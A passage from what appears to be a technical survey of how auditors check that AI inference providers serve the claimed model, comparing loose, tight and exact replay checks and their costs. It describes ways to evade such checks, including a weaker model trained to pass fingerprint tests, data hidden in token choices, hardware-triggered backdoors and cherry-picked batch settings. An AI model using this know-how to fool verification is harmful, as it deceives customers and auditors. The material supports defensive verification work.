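Even an accurate test gives weak evidence against a particular provider if few providers cheat. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute and the one-word test has false positive and false negative rates of 7.3 percent. It would flag about 46 of the 50 and about 69 of the 950 others, so about 60 percent of the flags would be false. Repeating the same test would not clear an honest service whose settings differ from the reference, because the difference would appear every time.

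An investigator would need evidence beyond the answers to establish intent, such as internal messages, server records or a pattern that accident cannot explain. One such pattern would be serving the real model only to suspected auditors. None of these audits reports this, but most were not designed to look for it.

A pass means only that the auditor found no difference large enough for the test to detect, on those prompts, on that day. An 8-bit copy would nearly always have passed Gao and colleagues' character test. A provider can also prepare for an audit, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites an experiment called GhostPrint in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks.

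There appears to be no confirmed public case of a provider deliberately hiding a change within a known tolerance. No motive has been established for the deviations in these audits, and the ones that Moonshot and Anthropic explained came from settings, templates, bugs and product decisions. The audited services also did not publish a tolerance band for customers to check, so their providers had no known limit to stay within. The absence of a case is therefore weak evidence that nobody would try. A change within the band would raise no alarm and would probably be discovered only through a leak, an inspection or a stricter check.

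## Comparisons of loose, tight and exact checks

The commercial services in the audits published no tolerance that customers could check against. A verifier with more bargaining power, such as a large customer or a treaty inspector, can set one and decide how strict to be. It can lower the threshold, compare the runs in finer detail, reduce the numerical noise between honest runs that the threshold has to allow for, or require the two runs to match exactly, bit for bit.

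### A smaller threshold

Lowering the threshold gives a firm guarantee if the verifier compares the model's final probabilities. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measures the gap between two runs of a text classifier by total variation distance, as Guo and colleagues did for tokens. If the distance is D, the top answer's probability has fallen by at most D and a rival's has risen by at most D, so an answer that leads by more than 2D cannot have changed, even if the provider chose the deviation. A threshold of 0.1 protects answers that lead by more than 20 percentage points, and one of 0.01 protects those that lead by more than 2. Neither fully protects a decision that depends on the probability itself, such as a filter that blocks every message scoring above 0.8.

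The threshold must be high enough to accept honest runs despite their numerical noise. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small classifiers and changed only the batch shape. In FP32, no label changed in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 10⁻⁵. In BF16, one prediction moved by 56.7 percentage points. A threshold that accepted that BF16 run would have to be at least 0.567. It would protect no answer, because a threshold protects only answers whose lead is more than twice its size, and no lead can exceed 100 points. In FP32, a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would have accepted every honest run in this test and protected every answer with a lead of more than 0.002 points.

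### What false alarms cost

A threshold tight enough to flag some of the numerical variation in honest runs produces false accusations. If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs, 10,000 honest audits produce about 100 false accusations. Auditing a flagged provider again helps only if the errors are random from one audit to the next, in which case about one honest run in 10,000 would fail twice.

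Penalties raise the cost further. In *EigenAI*, operators post a stake, which they lose if a committee repeats the run and gets a different result. The paper gives a cheat's expected gain as

(1 − π)G − πS,

where π is the chance of a challenge, G is the gain from cheating and S is the stake. To make cheating unprofitable, πS must exceed (1 − π)G. But if the check also fails a share f of honest runs, honest operators lose πfS per run on average, which is then at least f(1 − π)G. With rare challenges, this is about f × G. If cheating would gain 50 cents per answer and the false positive rate is 1 percent, honest operators lose about half a cent per answer. Challenging less often does not reduce this loss, because the stake has to rise to compensate.

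A verifier can reduce false accusations by running a loose check on every audited run and an exact replay only on the runs that fail it. In the example above, about 100 of the 10,000 runs would need the exact replay, which would clear them. But a dishonest change that fits within the loose threshold would never trigger the exact replay.

### A finer measure

A single distance over the whole model can hide a concentrated change. In the earlier example of one flipped exponent bit, the distance was 0.08 percent over all the weights, 1.8 percent over the affected matrix and 100 percent for the weight itself. Song found the same effect in the activations of a simulated 8-bit model, where checking every multiplication exposed far more of the bad computation than checking only between layers.

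Finer checks make more comparisons, and each one can raise a false alarm. TAO sets 44 limits for each operation, so a model with 5,000 operations has to pass 220,000 comparisons. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing an honest run, and the failures were independent, about 20 percent of honest runs would fail at least one. Yao and colleagues avoided this with a safety factor of three, which makes the limits looser. Even with no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 30 false accusations in 10,000 audits of honest runs.

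A finer measure does not reduce the noise, so it would not have exposed the kernel mistakes Chen planted, which were no larger than the differences between correct kernels.

### Less honest noise

A verifier can reduce the noise by using the same type of chip as the provider. Cankaya ran one prompt through Qwen2.5-7B on seven Nvidia products. Two versions of the A100 gave identical activations, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. All other pairs differed, including the A100 and the A40, which are both from the Ampere generation. The verifier therefore needs a chip with the same arithmetic circuits, and cannot always identify one by its product name or generation.

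Cankaya also tested how much a provider could misreport if the verifier used a different chip. The table compares the difference caused by a misreported setting, when one chip type replayed the other's run, with the difference caused by switching between the A100 and H100 alone. A ratio near 1 means the chip noise hides the false report.

| Misreported setting | While reading the prompt | While writing the answer |
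|---|---|---|
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| INT4 format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Kernel used for the same INT4 format | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

There is no hardware noise between matched chips, so even the small differences in the last three rows can be detected, provided the setting changes the numbers at all. Similarly, Token-DiFR could detect a slightly raised temperature only when the honest runs came from one setup.

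AFTUNE showed that moving from BF16 to FP32 also reduces the noise, but the provider has to serve in FP32, which doubles the memory for the weights. Recomputing only the borderline cases in a reference setting uses fewer resources. Kasa and colleagues did this for 22 percent of requests in a held-out test and detected all 44 changed labels.

### How exact recomputation works

Exact recomputation replaces the threshold with a test of equality. Cankaya's method leaves the provider's serving software unmodified and requires a record of the following:

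- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the provider served
- how the provider split the model across GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
- the versions of the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change while a service is running, so the provider only has to log one extra number per step. Services that read some prompts while writing answers to others must also log each request's stage and length. The verifier needs the sampling settings and the random seed to check the text as well as the arithmetic.

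For an exact check, the provider can hash one activation vector from deep in the network, such as the last layer's at the last token, instead of storing its activations. The verifier then checks that its own hash matches. Almost any change in the arithmetic before that point alters the hash, so an exact check needs far less data than a fine-grained tolerance check. The verifier should also compare logits or tokens, because the hash does not cover changes made after that layer.

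The main exception was a group of kernels for quantized models. Qwen3-8B repeated exactly in the AWQ format, and in GPTQ with the serving program's newer kernel, Marlin. With Marlin turned off, the program switched to an older GPTQ kernel, and repeated runs diverged because its threads add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking failed to repeat because of a similar step in its INT4 format.

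*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception. On an H100 with the default attention software, cuDNN, repeated runs of one prompt produced two or three different texts, even when it was the only prompt in the batch. One logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed all the text that followed. Disabling cuDNN made the runs identical.

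When a number format sets one rounding scale for an entire batch, the verifier needs all the requests in it, not just the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, the content of neighbouring requests never affected the result, but Kasa and colleagues found that it did when they ran classifiers in a dynamic 8-bit format of this kind. With batches of 256, changing the neighbours changed about 3.7 percent of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier.

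Exact replay also can't use the usual speedup of feeding in the finished text all at once. In Cankaya's tests on an A100, the noise from doing so hid the effect of the original batch size, so an exact replay has to follow the provider's steps one token at a time.

### Replaying without the provider's chip

A verifier that lacks the right chip, or distrusts it, can imitate its rounding in software. Cankaya built an emulator for ordinary processors that copies how the chip's matrix circuits cut off low digits, the chip's built-in approximations of exponentials and square roots, and the order in which each kernel adds its partial sums. Cankaya measured the built-in approximations by trying every possible input and storing the answers.

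The emulator reproduced every activation in a full run of Qwen3-4B on an A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It also matched individual blocks of layers on several other GPUs. It failed to match only a family of proprietary kernels that the H100 sometimes uses for short inputs. At 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the values in one multiplication differed, usually by one or two of the smallest possible steps, but at 250 tokens the mismatch disappeared.

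In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding rules by experiment. To find which numbers a chip adds together first, they gave one group of products huge values that cancel out and gave the others tiny values. If the chip sums that group separately, the huge values cancel before they can cause the tiny ones to be lost to rounding, and the result is the same as if the group were zero. On Ampere chips, the running total and the first eight products form such a group. The newer Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 products at once.

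Badash and colleagues' simulator matched the GPU on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. But it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the weight multiplications for a 6,000-token request to an 8-billion-weight model would take about nine hours. They have not yet applied the simulator to a whole model.

Cankaya is more optimistic about the hardware needed. Replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens a day, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three server processors at full speed, or perhaps 30 after allowing for the emulator's overhead. At the speed of Hawkeye's simulator, the same work would take more than 15,000 M4 Pro computers. Badash and colleagues have not optimised their code, so the hardware needed probably lies between the two estimates, but software replay at scale depends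 on an emulator much faster than theirs.

### What equality costs the provider

If the provider does not want to log batch sizes, it has to make results independent of them. The effect of batch size is large enough to matter to customers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed one model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

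Thinking Machines Lab solved this with kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The widely quoted performance loss of about 20 percent refers only to its matrix-multiplication kernel. In its test of a whole server, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a throughput loss of 61.5 percent, but that figure is the increase in time. Throughput fell by 38 percent.

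Later systems keep more of the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues let the server use them but hold constant the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Qi and colleagues leave the kernels unchanged and fix the batch shape by padding requests to set lengths.

| Method | What the provider must do | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Log the batch size at each step | No slowdown |
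| *EigenAI* | Use fixed-order kernels on one chip type | 2–5% lower matrix-multiplication throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Fix the values that select kernels | 4–17% more time per token |
| Qi and colleagues | Fix the batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more time in vLLM |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Use fixed-order kernels throughout | 62% more time in a server test |
| Built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Use one cautious kernel per operation | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |

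The designers measured their own systems, on different models and workloads, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The highest figures for the built-in modes come from overloaded servers with growing queues. Detent needs retuning when traffic changes, and with settings chosen for one kind of traffic, it took up to 4.17 times as long on another. Padding also adds substantial overhead in some workloads, including 43.5 percent in one group of four requests.

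Batch-independent kernels also make exact checks faster. In tests on three models, Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers per model in different batches and also recomputed them from the finished text, and every result matched bit for bit. A verifier with the same setup can therefore recompute answers from the finished text, which is the faster method, and still require an exact match.

But these kernels hide the batch size, which some verifiers want to know. Cankaya's treaty inspector is looking for undeclared work on a monitored machine, and extra requests in a batch would detectably change the rounding in an ordinary kernel. Such an inspector might require kernels that are sensitive to batch size.

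Exact checks can still raise false alarms, because any unrecorded difference counts as a failure. *EigenAI*'s developers found that faulty memory broke the match until they turned on error correction. After that, all 10,000 runs on H100s matched, but A100 results never matched H100 results. Even with no failures in 10,000 runs, the true failure rate could be about 3 in 10,000, so 10,000 honest audits might produce three false accusations, compared with 100 for the 1 percent check.

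### Which changes each step stops

In the table, "closes" means the step exposes the change whenever the verifier replays an affected run, "narrows" means the step gives the provider less room to hide a change, and "leaves" means the step makes no real difference.

| Change | Smaller threshold | Finer measure | Less honest noise | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations altered to change an answer | narrows | narrows | narrows | closes |
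| Quantized or smaller model | narrows | narrows | narrows | closes |
| A few weights edited after the commitment | narrows | narrows | narrows | closes |
| Data hidden in token choices | narrows | narrows | narrows | closes, if the provider controls neither seed nor settings |
| Cheaper model writes the text, real model supplies the activations | leaves | leaves | leaves | closes, if the check covers seeded tokens |
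| Forged training record made of tiny steps | leaves | narrows | leaves | closes |
| Provider picks the chip or batch size that gives the answer it wants | leaves | leaves | narrows | leaves |
| Model altered before its hash was published | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| False answer that nobody replays | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Behaviour that appears only in another setting | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |
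| Verifier's reference is wrong | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |

The fifth row assumes a check on activations, which are genuine in this case. In the training row, the finer measure is a threshold that scales with the size of the step. Exact replay is also harder for training than for answers, because some gradient kernels add numbers in whatever order their threads finish. Cankaya notes that deterministic alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them.

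### What survives at zero tolerance

A provider that chooses the settings can still exploit legitimate rounding differences. It could run a request at several batch sizes, keep the answer it prefers, and log the batch size that produced it. An exact replay would accept that answer because the arithmetic is correct. The verifier can prevent this by fixing the settings in advance. In *EigenAI*, the customer's signed request specifies the chip, software, sampling rule and seed before the operator starts.

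Extra work that does not affect the recorded numbers also goes unnoticed. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A provider could add an undeclared request in those cases. It could also report the right batch size but lie about what the other requests contained, unless the verifier replays the whole batch.

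An exact check also cannot detect a change made before the owner published the hash, because it confirms only that the provider ran the committed file.

Checking for exact equality makes sampling more efficient because one mismatch is enough to reveal a deviation. If a deviation is 100 times rarer, an exact check needs 100 times as many replays to detect it, while a tolerance check can need 10,000 times as many tokens. Cankaya calculates that 32,000 replays give a 96 percent chance of drawing at least one false record when one in 10,000 is false.

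However, replays remain a tiny fraction of the traffic. Cankaya's example of two trillion tokens a day amounts to more than 300 million requests of 6,000 tokens. If a provider falsified a single answer, the chance that 3,200 replays would include it is about 1 in 100,000.

A check that runs in the provider's setting can miss behaviour that depends on that setting, such as the hardware-triggered backdoors that changed a label between two types of GPU. Ordinary models also behave differently in different settings. Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from FP32 on a GPU to an 8-bit format on a CPU without altering the trained weights. In the most sensitive type of classifier, 5.6 percent of labels changed on average, and 39 percent in the worst case. An exact replay in the 8-bit setting would reproduce every changed label, so a customer who tested the FP32 version would discover the difference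 only by comparing the two settings.

The reference can also be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues define honesty relative to a specification that lists the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. If the verifier's specification contains an outdated chat template, honest providers that use the corrected one will fail the check. If both sides use the same faulty software, their results will match and still be wrong. Exact replay makes this problem more likely, because the verifier has to copy the provider's software, including any bugs. A compiler fault like the one that disrupted Claude's token selection in 2025 could appear in both runs.

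One remedy is to check the software before anyone uses it. *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification, a proof that code meets a written specification, to show that a single-GPU inference engine is deterministic. This avoids replaying every request, but the customer still has to know that the provider is running the verified engine with the right weights.
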